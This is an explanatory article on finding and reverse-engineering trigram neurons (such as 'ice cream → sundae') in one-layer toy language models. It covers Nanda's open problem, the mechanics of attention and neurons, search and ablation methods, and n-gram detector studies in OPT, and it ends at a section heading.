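# Trigram neurons in one-layer language models: finding them and explaining how they work

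## The problem Nanda set and the models it concerns

A trigram neuron is a single unit in a language model that responds when one particular word follows another, and makes a particular third word more likely to come next. The usual example is "ice cream → sundae", where the unit responds to "ice" followed by "cream" and makes "sundae" more likely. Searching for such units is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use the numbers inside a trained network to work out what procedure it has learned.

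Neel Nanda, who once worked on Anthropic's interpretability team and is now at Google DeepMind, posed the problem in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), a series of posts listing research questions for people new to the field. The volunteer-run tracker *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* words item 1.3, which concerns one-layer models, as "Look for trigram neurons and try to reverse engineer them". Nanda warns readers to check that a bigram or a skip-trigram, two simpler mechanisms, cannot easily do the same job.

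Nanda rated the problem B and marked it with an asterisk. His scale runs from A, for problems that a beginner with some preparation might finish in a few days to two weeks, to D, for ambitious ideas that still need scoping. A beginner can approach a B problem but should expect to spend at least several weeks on it. The asterisk marks problems that Nanda personally finds exciting. He calls the ratings, and especially the time estimates, very rough guesses.

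### From "ice cream" to "sundae"

Language models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the manual for Nanda's open-source research library TransformerLens, shows some of the oddities of tokens. A token usually includes the space before it, so " how" and "how" are different tokens. Common words stay whole and rarer ones break into pieces. "Ice cream sundae" is therefore a three-token pattern only if each word is one token. If " sundae" splits in two, the neuron has to promote the first piece. "Ice" at the start of a sentence is also a different token from " ice" mid-sentence, so a neuron for the phrase may have to recognise several token sequences.

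After reading "ice cream", the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, then

P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u.

Adding 1 to the logit of " sundae" makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to any other token. Rare words start with much lower logits than common ones. In TransformerLens, GPT-2 Small adds a constant to each token's logit regardless of the text. This constant is about 7.0 for the comma and about −3.8 for the tokens where it is lowest. All else being equal, that gap makes the comma some 50,000 times more likely than those tokens. The constant for " sundae" is probably not among the very lowest, but whatever promotes " sundae" after "ice cream" still has to offset a low starting logit.

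Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. At the position of " cream", the stream starts as the model's learned vector for that token plus some information about position. Attention heads then add to the stream by moving information from some earlier positions to the current one. This is the only way information about " ice" can reach the position of " cream". The stream then goes through the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a layer of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the result back to the stream. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into logits.

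One round of attention and one MLP make a layer. In a model with a single layer, and leaving aside a rescaling step before the end, the score for " sundae" is a plain sum:

logit of " sundae" = constant + effect of the current token + effects of the attention heads + effects of the neurons.

Nanda's warning concerns bigrams and skip-trigrams. A bigram predicts the next token from the current token alone, so " cream" makes " sundae" more likely whatever came before. A skip-trigram has the form "A … B → C", where A occurs anywhere earlier in the text, B is the current token and C is the prediction. An attention head implements one if it attends from " cream" to an earlier " ice" and makes " sundae" more likely. A true trigram requires A and B to be adjacent. Three pieces of text can distinguish these mechanisms, at least in their pure forms.

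| Text so far | Bigram | Skip-trigram | Trigram neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sour cream" | raises " sundae" | no effect | no effect |
| "ice for her knee, and hand cream" | raises " sundae" | raises " sundae" | no effect |
| "ice cream" | raises " sundae" | raises " sundae" | raises " sundae" |

Real heads make the distinction less clear, because a head that attends mainly to the position just before the current one would not respond to the hand cream example either. It would still have another weakness, because the token a head attends to determines what the head adds, while the current token affects only how strongly it attends. If one head handles both "ice cream → sundae" and "ice hockey → rink" by attending to " ice", it will add some " sundae" and some " rink" in both cases. Item 1.18 on Nanda's list is the question of whether a one-layer model with an MLP fixes such skip-trigram bugs.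 A trigram neuron would be one way to fix them, since it can respond to one pair and not the other.

By that standard, "ice cream → sundae" is a fairly easy example. " cream" alone makes a dessert word more likely, " ice" does so slightly, and a model without any neurons might largely predict "sundae" by adding the two effects. A better test would be a phrase whose words reveal little about the next token separately but much more together.

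Models have good reason to be expected to learn such patterns somewhere. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 snapshots of language models in training with simple counts of word sequences. Early in training, the models' predictions tracked the frequency of single words, then of pairs, then of longer runs, in three different architectures. Word frequency, sequence counts and similarity of meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models assigned to words. These results describe the models' behaviour, and a model can match trigram statistics without having a neuron dedicated to any one trigram.

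### The toy models

Nanda trained and publicly released twelve small models for work like this. They have one to four layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide, compared with 768 in GPT-2 Small. Each was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% from C4, a collection of web text, and 20% from Python code. Programs are full of short fixed sequences, so some of the clearest trigrams may come from code rather than English.

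Three of the twelve have a single layer. The model attn-only-1l has attention heads and no MLP, hence no neurons at all. The other two, gelu-1l and solu-1l, have 2,048 neurons each and differ in their activation function, the nonlinear step inside the neuron. GELU is the standard choice. It multiplies the neuron's weighted sum x by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x, so that large positive sums pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero. SoLU, which Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret, multiplies each neuron's sum by a softmax taken over the whole layer:

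SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

A neuron with a large sum therefore damps the other neurons in the layer, which encourages the model to represent a feature of the text with one neuron instead of spreading it over many. Each neuron's output in solu-1l also depends on the other neurons' inputs, so an explanation of a trigram neuron there must account for the rest of the layer's activity on the same text. This isn't necessary for gelu-1l.

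Models with the same number of layers started from the same random weights and were trained on the data in the same order, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the activation function. The attention-only model, attn-only-1l, is a natural control, because if it completes a phrase as well as gelu-1l does, the phrase probably doesn't need a neuron. Nanda also saved about 200 snapshots of each model during training, enough to see roughly when a given neuron developed its function. The models are designed for text that begins with a special token and will probably work poorly without it, so entering only "ice cream" can give a misleading result.

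The models are still in use. In August 2026, the page for solu-1l on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Nanda, *SoLU 1L512W C4 Code*) showed 23,007 downloads over the preceding month. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, version 3.0 of the library deprecated the loading command that Nanda recommended, but the command continues to work throughout the 3.x releases.

### Why begin with one layer

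When Nanda wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers understood very little of what happened inside MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters. He knew of nobody who had reverse engineered the weights of an interpretable neuron, even in a one-layer language model, and of no published example of a fully understood neuron in a transformer of any size. In item 1.3, he proposed a kind of neuron simple enough that somebody might reverse engineer it.

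Neurons are easier to explain in a one-layer model because, as the sum above shows, each neuron's output adds directly to the logits and nothing else in the model uses it. We can therefore inspect its whole effect on the prediction. The model's inputs and outputs are also easy to interpret, since it takes in tokens and produces scores for tokens. In a deeper model, a neuron that responds to "ice cream" might not directly affect the score for " sundae". It might instead signal that the text is about dessert, which later layers would use, and explaining the neuron would then require explaining how those layers use its output.

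Nanda acknowledges that toy models are not the goal, since researchers want to understand real models, preferably the largest ones. His main reason for studying small models is that they contain circuits (parts that carry out a recognisable computation) that also appear in large ones. His example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in an article and " Michael" comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier " Michael" and predicts " Jordan". Researchers first found these heads in two-layer attention-only models and have since seen them in every model they examined. Nanda also argues, with less confidence, that toy models teach researchers which methods and ways of thinking work.

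The induction head supports studying toy models in general better than it supports studying this particular problem. It needs two layers, so it is no evidence that anything peculiar to one-layer models carries over to larger models. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda writes that the bolder hypothesis, that a limited family of circuits reflects deep principles of how networks learn, is probably false. He guesses that lessons from toy models carry over often enough to justify a good deal of exploration, provided somebody checks that they do.

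The part of a trigram neuron's job most likely to carry over is recognizing the pair of tokens. The same glossary gives the property of being the last token in the phrase "Eiffel Tower" as an example of a transformer feature, which a model recalling facts can look up to arrive at Paris. Joining " Tower" to the token before it is the same task as joining " cream" to " ice". One-layer models are unusual in the second part of the job, raising the logit of one particular next token, because their neurons can act only on the logits.

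### Where the problem stands

Nobody has told the people who keep the list that they have solved item 1.3. Jay Bailey, an early volunteer, set up the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* with one column for finished work and another for work in progress. Both were blank for this item in September 2025, and also in March 2026 in the newer tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Another page, *Toy language models*, still included the item in April 2026, but it has no columns for work done.

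An empty cell is weak evidence that nobody has worked on a problem, since the trackers depend on people reporting their own projects. But the spreadsheet was still in use in May 2025, when someone signed up for a neighbouring problem on deeper attention-only models. The gap also extends beyond trigrams, since all eight problems under "Understanding neurons" (1.1 to 1.8) had nothing beside them in the spreadsheet. Many of the problems about small models trained on arithmetic or sorting, by contrast, had links to finished work.

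Part of the reason may be that researchers' attention moved elsewhere. In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the top of the series saying it was fairly out of date and no longer a reliable guide to problems worth working on. He singled out its omission of sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the activity of many neurons as a smaller number of active features drawn from a much larger set. That approach does not assume that a pattern like "ice cream → sundae" has its own neuron.

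## How one neuron can complete a three-token pattern

A one-layer model has all the parts it needs to build a neuron for "ice cream → sundae". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) mostly covers models without neurons, but an appendix gives the formulas for a one-layer model with an MLP. The sums are short enough to follow by hand.

### From two tokens to one logit

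At " cream", the residual stream already holds the vector for " cream", but information about " ice" has to come from an attention head. At each position, a head gives the current and earlier tokens weights that add up to one. It multiplies each token's vector by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream. A previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on the token just before the current one, so at " cream" it adds a transformed copy of the vector for " ice". The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues trained tended to have a few heads whose attention depended mainly on position, including one that attended either to the current token or to the one before it.

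The token " ice" adds a different vector to the residual stream when it is one position back than when it is at the current position, because the head's matrix transforms it. A neuron can use this difference to respond to "ice cream" but not to "cream ice".

The neuron then computes its pre-activation, the weighted sum that goes into its nonlinear function:

x = w · e(current token) + Σₕ Σᵢ Aₕ(i) [w · Mₕ e(token i)] + b

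Here w is the neuron's list of input weights, b is its bias (a constant), e(t) is the vector for token t, Mₕ is the matrix of head h, and Aₕ(i) is the fraction of its attention that head h gives to position i. If one head attends only to the previous token and the neuron ignores the other heads, the formula reduces to

x = contribution of current token + contribution of previous token + bias.

We can calculate both contributions for every token in the vocabulary from the weights alone. The input side of the neuron then amounts to two lists of about 50,000 numbers each. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a convolutional network, often used for images, in which a neuron has separate weights for each relative position.

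The nonlinear function f turns x into the neuron's activation, which changes the logit of each token t by

f(x) · [v · u(t)],

where v is the neuron's list of output weights and u(t) is the unembedding's vector for t. The part in brackets is a fixed number for each token, so it gives a third list: how far one unit of activation raises or lowers every possible next token. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used such a list to check a neuron in a one-layer model that seemed to fire on base64, a way of writing data as apparently random letters and digits. The neuron raised the logits of random-looking, mixed-case tokens and lowered those of common English words. For a trigram neuron, " sundae" should be near the top of the list.

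The numbers in this example are invented. The token " ice" in the previous position adds 2 to the neuron's pre-activation, " cream" in the current position adds 2, and all other tokens add nothing. The bias is −3. The activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit of activation adds 4 to the logit of " sundae".

| Text so far | Previous token | Current token | Bias | Pre-activation | After ReLU | Added to " sundae" |
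|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ice cream" | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "ice cube" | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| "shaving cream" | 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| "shaving cube" | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 4 to the logit makes " sundae" about 55 times as likely relative to any token whose logit the neuron doesn't change. The bias sets how much input it takes to make the neuron fire. With a bias of −4 or lower, it would never fire, and with a bias above −2, either word alone would make it fire.

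Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe the same mechanism for "social security". A previous-token head supplies "social", the current token's own vector supplies "security", and the neuron computes a logical AND. In their version, each feature has size 1 and the neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1). They also measured the weights of every neuron in seven Pythia models and found that large input weights and large negative biases were most common in the early layers. They interpret this as a sign that many features share the same neurons. But a neuron that detected just one pair would also need a negative bias, so the pattern fits the AND mechanism but doesn't show how many phrases each neuron detects.

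### Why adding up the evidence falls short

Suppose the model had no threshold and simply added a score for the previous token to a score for the current one. Write p for the first, c for the second and k for a constant. Then

[p(ice) + c(cream) + k] + [p(shaving) + c(cube) + k] = [p(ice) + c(cube) + k] + [p(shaving) + c(cream) + k],

since both sides contain the same terms. If "ice cream" gains 4 and "shaving cube" gains 0, then "ice cube" and "shaving cream" must gain 4 between them. The model can split this evenly or load it all onto one phrase, but it can't get rid of it. The ReLU neuron can, because its threshold discards the 2 that each word contributes alone.

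The error matters more for common continuations. An even split makes " sundae" about seven times as likely after "ice cube", but that hardly matters if the starting probability was one in a million.

### What attention can do without neurons

An attention-only model has no ReLU or GELU, but it isn't purely additive. These details matter for Nanda's warning that a simpler mechanism might do what the neuron does.

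As described earlier, the current token can scale what a single head adds when it attends to an earlier token, but can't change which next tokens that output promotes. Elhage and colleagues write this as f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c), where a is the earlier token, b the current one and c the possible next one. Their example is a head that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It has to attend to " keep" from both " in" and " at", and attending to " keep" has to raise the logits of both " mind" and " bay". Suppose full attention to " keep" adds 4 to each of those logits, and the head gives " keep" half its attention in both cases. It then adds 2 to both logits whether the current token is " in" or " at", so it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Attending less from " in" would weaken the right completion along with the wrong one.

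Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights of their one-layer models, though they picked the more interesting examples for the paper. They suspect that the head still helps on balance. Other parts of the model can also partly offset the errors. For example, the direct effect of " in" could make " bay" less likely whether or not " keep" came earlier. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that neurons could correct these errors, but they do not report finding one that does.

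With more than one head, attention can sometimes avoid the error altogether. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes small one-layer attention models trained on sequences with many skip-trigrams that began with the same token but needed different completions. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explains how two heads could learn a large number of them perfectly.

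In the ice cream example, the first head attends to " cream" when the current token is " cream", and adds 4 to " sundae". The second head attends to " ice" if it is present and adds nothing. If " ice" is missing, the second head also attends to " cream" and subtracts 4, cancelling the first. The result is 4 for "ice cream" and 0 for "shaving cream". After "ice cube", neither head attends to " cream", so neither affects " sundae". The ReLU neuron produces the same pattern. The heads in the toy experiment attended to the first token anywhere earlier in the text, but attention can also depend on position, so a head could in principle attend to " ice" only in the previous position. The roles were less clearly separated in the models that Anthropic trained, where each head handled some of the skip-trigrams.

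This is consistent with the algebra above because a head's attention weights always add up to one. More attention to " ice" leaves less for " cream", so the effect of one token depends on which others are present.

The same point led to a dispute about the framework paper, in which Elhage and colleagues say that one-layer attention-only models can be understood as a bigram table combined with several skip-trigram tables. Some readers wrongly took this to mean that the two are mathematically equivalent. Suppose a language has only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. After Q, the model has to predict T or F, and no single earlier letter helps, because each appears equally often with T and with F. Skip-trigram tables add up a score for each earlier letter, so T's lead over F after ACQ plus its lead after BDQ must equal its lead after ADQ plus its lead after BCQ. But the first two leads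 need to be positive and the last two negative, so the tables can't predict all four strings correctly.

A model with two heads can solve the problem. If B is present, the first head attends to it and adds nothing; otherwise it attends to C and promotes T, or to D and promotes F. If A is present, the second head attends to it and adds nothing; otherwise it attends to C and promotes F, or to D and promotes T. Critics of the framework concluded that researchers can't interpret an attention weight without knowing which other tokens are competing for attention. They imagined a head that links related nouns in news articles but is turned off in computer code because it attends to programming keywords instead. Its skip-trigram table would list the noun pairs but wouldn't show that the head stops linking them in code.

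Chris Olah, who led the framework project, replied that this behaviour is competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to proteins, where one that binds strongly can block another, but it still makes sense to say that each has a binding affinity. He also said that when the paper called heads independent of one another, it did not mean that the skip-trigrams within a head were independent too. He acknowledged that he had not realised competition could produce this behaviour. The paper mentions in a footnote that attention depends on all the earlier tokens, but makes no further use of this fact. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a table that leaves out the competition still counts as an explanation. The answer depends on how much competition there is in trained models.

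A pair of heads could also explain a model's success on "ice cream", "ice cube" and "shaving cream", so that success doesn't prove the model has a trigram neuron. A neuron is probably the easier solution, though. The models in the framework paper typically had 12 heads, whereas gelu-1l has 2,048 neurons, and the two-head trick requires one head to cancel another precisely.

### Complications in real models

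The worked example leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it reaches the neurons. The model subtracts the average of the numbers in the stream, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Researchers can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. The divisor, s, depends on the whole stream, so it varies from text to text. Including it changes the pre-activation for "ice cream" to (2 + 2)/s − 3. The neuron fires on "ice cream" only if s is below 4/3, and it wrongly fires on "ice cube" if s is below 2/3, so it tolerates only limited variation in s.

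A second normalisation, just before the unembedding, rescales the neuron's effect on the logits. The neuron might add 4 to the logit for " sundae" in one text and 3 in another. At any one position, the normalisation divides the outputs of all heads and neurons by the same number, so it doesn't affect which contributes most.

GELU has a softer threshold than ReLU. In the example, "ice cream" would add 3.4 to " sundae" instead of 4. "Ice cube" and "shaving cream" would each subtract 0.6, making " sundae" about half as likely. Larger weights make the threshold sharper. If we doubled the three input numbers to 4, 4 and −6 and halved the output effect to 2, "ice cream" would add 3.9 and the other two phrases would each subtract only 0.1.

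Gurnee and colleagues speculate that the curved part of GELU near zero is useful in itself. There the function is roughly x/2 + 0.4x². If x is the sum of a contribution p from the previous token and c from the current one, squaring it produces the term 2pc, which is zero unless both are present. A neuron could thus give a graded response to a pair of tokens, with no clear threshold. Such a neuron might be harder to recognise than the one in the table.

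SoLU models need more care. SoLU on its own made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller, so Anthropic's researchers added an extra layer normalisation directly after it, which removed the penalty. This step divides all the activations in the layer by their spread and cancels the denominator of the softmax:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

Because of the extra normalisation, neurons reduce one another's effect on the logits. Before that step, and ignoring the common denominator, the neuron in the example would produce 2.7 for "ice cream" and −0.4 for each near miss. The effect on the " sundae" logit depends on the rest of the layer. If few other neurons are active, the normalisation enlarges small activations.

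Researchers usually look at SoLU neurons before the extra normalisation, where they seem cleaner. In the SoLU study, Elhage and colleagues spent a minute or two on each of several hundred neurons, looking for a single rule that explained most of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. But when one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after the normalisation than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded. They later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. A neuron in a SoLU model could therefore look like a perfect "ice cream" detector and still make " sundae" slightly more or less likely on unrelated text.

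The formula for the pre-activation assumes that attention runs before the MLP, as it does in Llama. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), GPT-J and Pythia run the two in parallel. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) explains that in GPT-J, the MLP's input is the residual stream before the layer's attention heads have added anything. First-layer neurons in such models therefore receive information only about the current token, so a one-layer model with this design could not contain a trigram neuron. Gurnee and colleagues excluded Pythia's first layer from their analysis of word pairs for the same reason.

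### Predicting first-layer neurons from the weights

The largest simplification so far is assuming a perfect previous-token head. Real heads spread their attention over many tokens in proportions that change with the text, so we can't tell from the weights alone what input a neuron will receive. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) works around this problem for some heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where attention runs before the MLP.

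Gibson approximates a head's attention to each earlier token as a product of two factors, one for the token's position and one for its content. The head divides each product by the sum of all of them, so that the results add up to one. This sum is hard to handle because it depends on the entire text. But if a head spreads its attention widely and content has little effect on it, the sum averages over many tokens and stays fairly stable. Gibson measures it on a single "calibration text" and treats it as a constant elsewhere. Each word in the surrounding text then adds a predictable amount to each neuron's pre-activation.

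The method applies to six broad heads, and separating position from content misplaced about 5% of their attention. Among the neurons that these heads influence strongly, Gibson found hundreds that seem to respond to the general character of a text. One of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words like "favour", "colour" and "Labour" increase its activation, while "favor", "color" and "mom" decrease it. Gibson identified this neuron from the weights because it had not been active on the calibration text. Across 1,000 web texts, the six heads' predicted contribution to such neurons had a median correlation of 0.95 with their true contribution and left about 14% of the variance unexplained.

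These are good results for a real model with layer normalisation, and they suggest that the sums in this section can be used beyond invented examples. However, the predictions were less accurate for texts with an unusual share of common words such as "the" and "of", including the Bible. The approach also suits models like GPT-2, which add a position vector to each token's vector, but not models with rotary embeddings. Those models build position into the attention calculation, so the effect of position is harder to separate.

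For trigrams, the main limitation is the choice of heads. A previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on one token, so no averaging keeps the sum stable. Gibson also replaced the current token with " the" in every test, so one of the two inputs that an "ice cream" neuron has to combine never changed.

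## How to find n-gram neurons, and what searches have found

Finding a trigram neuron should be easier than explaining how it works. Nanda's problem list includes an item that asks readers to look for neurons, in any model, that consistently activate on a pair of tokens and raise the logits of plausible next tokens. He rates this one grade easier than item 1.3, which also involves reverse engineering the neuron. A reader who had loaded solu-1l asked Nanda where to begin, and his reply, combined with his other tips, gives a search procedure for one-layer models.

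### Searching a one-layer model

The search begins by finding text on which neurons matter. This can be done by running gelu-1l and attn-only-1l over the same passages and comparing the natural log probability each gives to the actual next token. A much higher value from gelu-1l suggests that the MLP helped. Nanda recommends a floor of −6 on the log probabilities, a probability of about 0.25%, so that the list of largest gaps doesn't fill up with tokens that attn-only-1l merely got very wrong. The numbers here are invented.

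| Actual next token | gelu-1l | attn-only-1l | Gap | Gap with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5% | 0.01% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Token B | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 7.6 | 0 |

Without the floor, token B would rank first, although neither model expected it.

A gap alone doesn't show that a neuron stores a trigram, because neurons may also store bigrams. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for small sets of parameters in GPT-2 and Pythia models that could predict the next token from the current one with all other parameters set to zero. About 10 million parameters, not counting the token vectors, were enough regardless of model size, and the largest share was in the first MLP layer. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters gave log probabilities that correlated at 0.96 with those from real bigram statistics. Removing the bigram parameters reduced the models to repeating a single frequent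 token, while removing a random set of the same size had almost no effect. The first MLP layer also held the largest share in untrained models, so its role may partly reflect the architecture or the method.

Chang and Bergen did not study one-layer models. Nanda's toy models can store many bigrams in their token vectors, but a stream of 512 numbers can't hold an exact table for some 50,000 tokens, so the neurons may well supply part of that table. A gap at " sundae" could come from neurons that respond to " cream" alone. Replacing " ice" with " sour" is a quick check, because a gap that remains after the change depends little on " ice".

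The next step is direct logit attribution, which measures how much each neuron adds to the logit of the correct token. Nanda advises comparing the logits of a right and a wrong answer, in two prompts with the same number of tokens, so that anything common to both cancels. For a stricter test using the four phrases from the worked example, we can score each neuron by adding its contributions to " sundae" after "ice cream" and "shaving cube" and subtracting its contributions after "ice cube" and "shaving cream". A neuron that responds to " cream" alone, or that only adds up evidence from the two words, scores zero. The ReLU neuron in the example scores 4.

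Attribution can miss part of what a neuron does. A neuron can make " sundae" more likely by lowering the logits of other tokens, or by changing the size of the residual stream and hence the final normalisation, but neither effect appears in its contribution to the " sundae" logit. A neuron with a high score for " sundae" may also promote other tokens. Nanda points out that one neuron could promote " sundae", " parlour" and " cone" together, since its output vector can be the sum of the vectors that promote each token.

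For each neuron that scores well, the researcher then reads the texts that activate it most. Nanda's website Neuroscope shows the top 20 texts for every neuron in a range of models, including his one-layer SoLU models. There he found a neuron close to what item 1.3 describes. Neuron 456 in a one-layer SoLU model activates on " the" after " love", apparently in the comments on arts and crafts blogs. It responds to a pair of tokens, but apparently only in a certain kind of text, and Nanda doesn't report which next tokens it promotes.

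Top texts suggest a hypothesis but can mislead, so the last step of the search is to edit them. This means replacing each token in turn with a random one, inserting tokens between the two that seem to matter, and cutting text from the front until the neuron stops responding. An "ice cream" neuron should still respond when everything before " ice" is removed, apart from the special token at the start, and should stop responding when a word is inserted between " ice" and " cream". Edits have to be made token by token. In Nanda's example, "Eiffel Tower" splits into " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower", and a neuron might not depend on "el" at all, which deleting whole words would not reveal.

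### Testing a candidate

Ablation shows whether the model uses the neuron. The researcher sets its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated prompt, and measures how much worse the model predicts " sundae" after "ice cream". Unlike attribution, ablation also detects when the neuron helps by suppressing other tokens. The result is easier to interpret in a one-layer model than in a deep one because no later layer can compensate for the missing neuron, though another neuron with the same function could still hide the effect. The reverse experiment, activation patching, copies the neuron's activation from "ice cream" into a run on "shaving cream". If the explanation is right, " sundae" should become more likely.

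These experiments use a few chosen prompts, so a neuron can pass them and still respond to many other things. Item 1.8 in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests writing the neuron's supposed behaviour as a short program and comparing the program's output with the neuron's activity over a large amount of text. For "ice cream", the program would return true if the current token is " cream" and the previous one is " ice", with variants for capitals and spaces. Suppose the phrase occurs 200 times and the neuron fires on 190 of them, but fires 1,000 times in all. The neuron then fires on 95% of the phrase's occurrences, but the phrase accounts for only 19% of its firings. A good explanation needs both figures to be high. GELU neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so the researcher also has to decide what counts as firing, and should check that the result doesn't depend on that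 choice.

In a one-layer model, we can also check the neuron by measuring how much of its pre-activation comes from each attention head and how much from the current token's own vector, as Nanda suggests. For a trigram neuron, both should contribute, and the heads involved should be attending to " ice".

### Attempts so far

Nobody seems to have published an attempt to find and reverse engineer a trigram neuron in gelu-1l or solu-1l. Researchers have built automated tools for interpreting neurons, but have mostly used them on deeper models. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), for example, studies a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer.

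The nearest published result also comes from a deeper model. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes late-layer neurons in a Pythia model that recognise a sequence common in German text and promote its continuation, which meets both parts of Nanda's definition. They do this only when neuron 669 in layer 3 is active, as it is on German text. Early in training, the model could predict the German trigrams almost as well with this neuron ablated, but the fully trained model depended on it heavily.

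A trigram neuron may have a third condition besides its two tokens. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* traces that condition to another neuron. In a one-layer model it can't come from another neuron, because the neurons don't feed into one another. But attention could supply similar information about the surrounding text, and the craft blogs in Nanda's example hint that it does. A test of an "ice cream" neuron should therefore include the phrase in recipes, news stories and code comments.

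### N-gram detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran the largest search for neurons that respond to fixed sequences, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 5 million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and computer code. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's output is exactly zero unless the neuron is active, and they recorded only whether each neuron was active. They loaded one layer at a time, which let them run even the largest model on a single graphics processor.

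Their criteria for a trigram detector resemble the comparison with a written rule, except that the data supply the rule:

1. Between 1 and 50 trigrams account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. From these, keep each trigram on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
3. The trigrams that remain must together still account for at least 95% of the activations.

Larger models had more trigram detectors, and each layer mostly covered trigrams that the layers below had not. The number of trigrams covered jumped sharply at 30 billion parameters. Voita and colleagues interpret the jump as a sign that larger models differ in kind from smaller ones and can represent broader families of features.

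Voita and colleagues define a trigram as three input tokens, though, whereas Nanda defines it as two input tokens and a completion. A neuron that fires once the model has read "ice cream sundae" would count for Voita and colleagues, but it doesn't help predict " sundae". In their terms, the neuron Nanda wants would be a bigram detector that also has a particular effect on the output. In their appendix, they sort neurons by the number of bigrams that trigger them, but they apply the full detector test only to single tokens and trigrams.

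Voita and colleagues examined the outputs of token detectors most closely. These neurons fire on one to five tokens, whatever came before. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of them, a small share given that a single layer contains more than 35,000 neurons. Most cover variants of one word. One detector fires on " weather", "Weather" and similar tokens. It raises the logits of " patterns" and " conditions" and lowers those of the "weather" tokens themselves. Over 80% of token detectors similarly lower the logits of the tokens that trigger them, which they interpret as removing information about the current token once the model no longer needs it.

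The "weather → patterns" neuron does for one token what a trigram neuron would do for two, so it is encouraging evidence that neurons can pair a narrow trigger with a sensible completion. Its suppression of the token just read may not carry over to Nanda's toy models. GPT-2 and similar models use the same vectors for reading tokens and predicting them, so a token's vector left in the residual stream directly raises that token's own logit, and something has to cancel that. The toy models use separate vectors, so there is less need for an "ice cream" neuron in gelu-1l to lower the logit of " cream".

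Unlike the other OPT models, the 350-million-parameter model has no neurons that respond to small sets of tokens, and every neuron activates at least once. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activate. The 350-million-parameter model also normalises the residual stream after each attention and MLP block, while the others normalise it before. Voita and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference. If so, a small design choice can determine whether n-gram detectors appear, and counts from OPT are a poor guide to how many gelu-1l should have.

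### A gap in the trigram criteria

The three criteria don't exclude a neuron that detects a single rare token. Suppose a token occurs 30 times in the text, each time after a different pair of tokens, and a neuron fires on it every time. Thirty trigrams then account for all of the neuron's activations, and the neuron fires whenever one of them occurs, so it passes as a trigram detector even though the first two tokens make no difference. Many tokens are this rare. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the average token appears only 100 times in 5 million tokens, and most appear less often.

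A neuron can pass even if it isn't selective for particular tokens. If it fires only 20 times, on 20 unrelated trigrams that each occur once, it meets every criterion, because firing on a trigram's only occurrence counts as firing 100% of the time. Voita and colleagues mention no minimum number of occurrences.

Both problems probably grow with model size, since larger OPT models have more token detectors and their active neurons fire less often. Part of the jump at 30 billion parameters could therefore come from neurons that don't detect trigrams, although neither trend obviously explains why the change is so abrupt. To settle whether the neurons detect trigrams, a search could require each trigram to occur at least, say, ten times and check that the neuron stops firing when the earlier tokens change.

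### Neurons that recur across models

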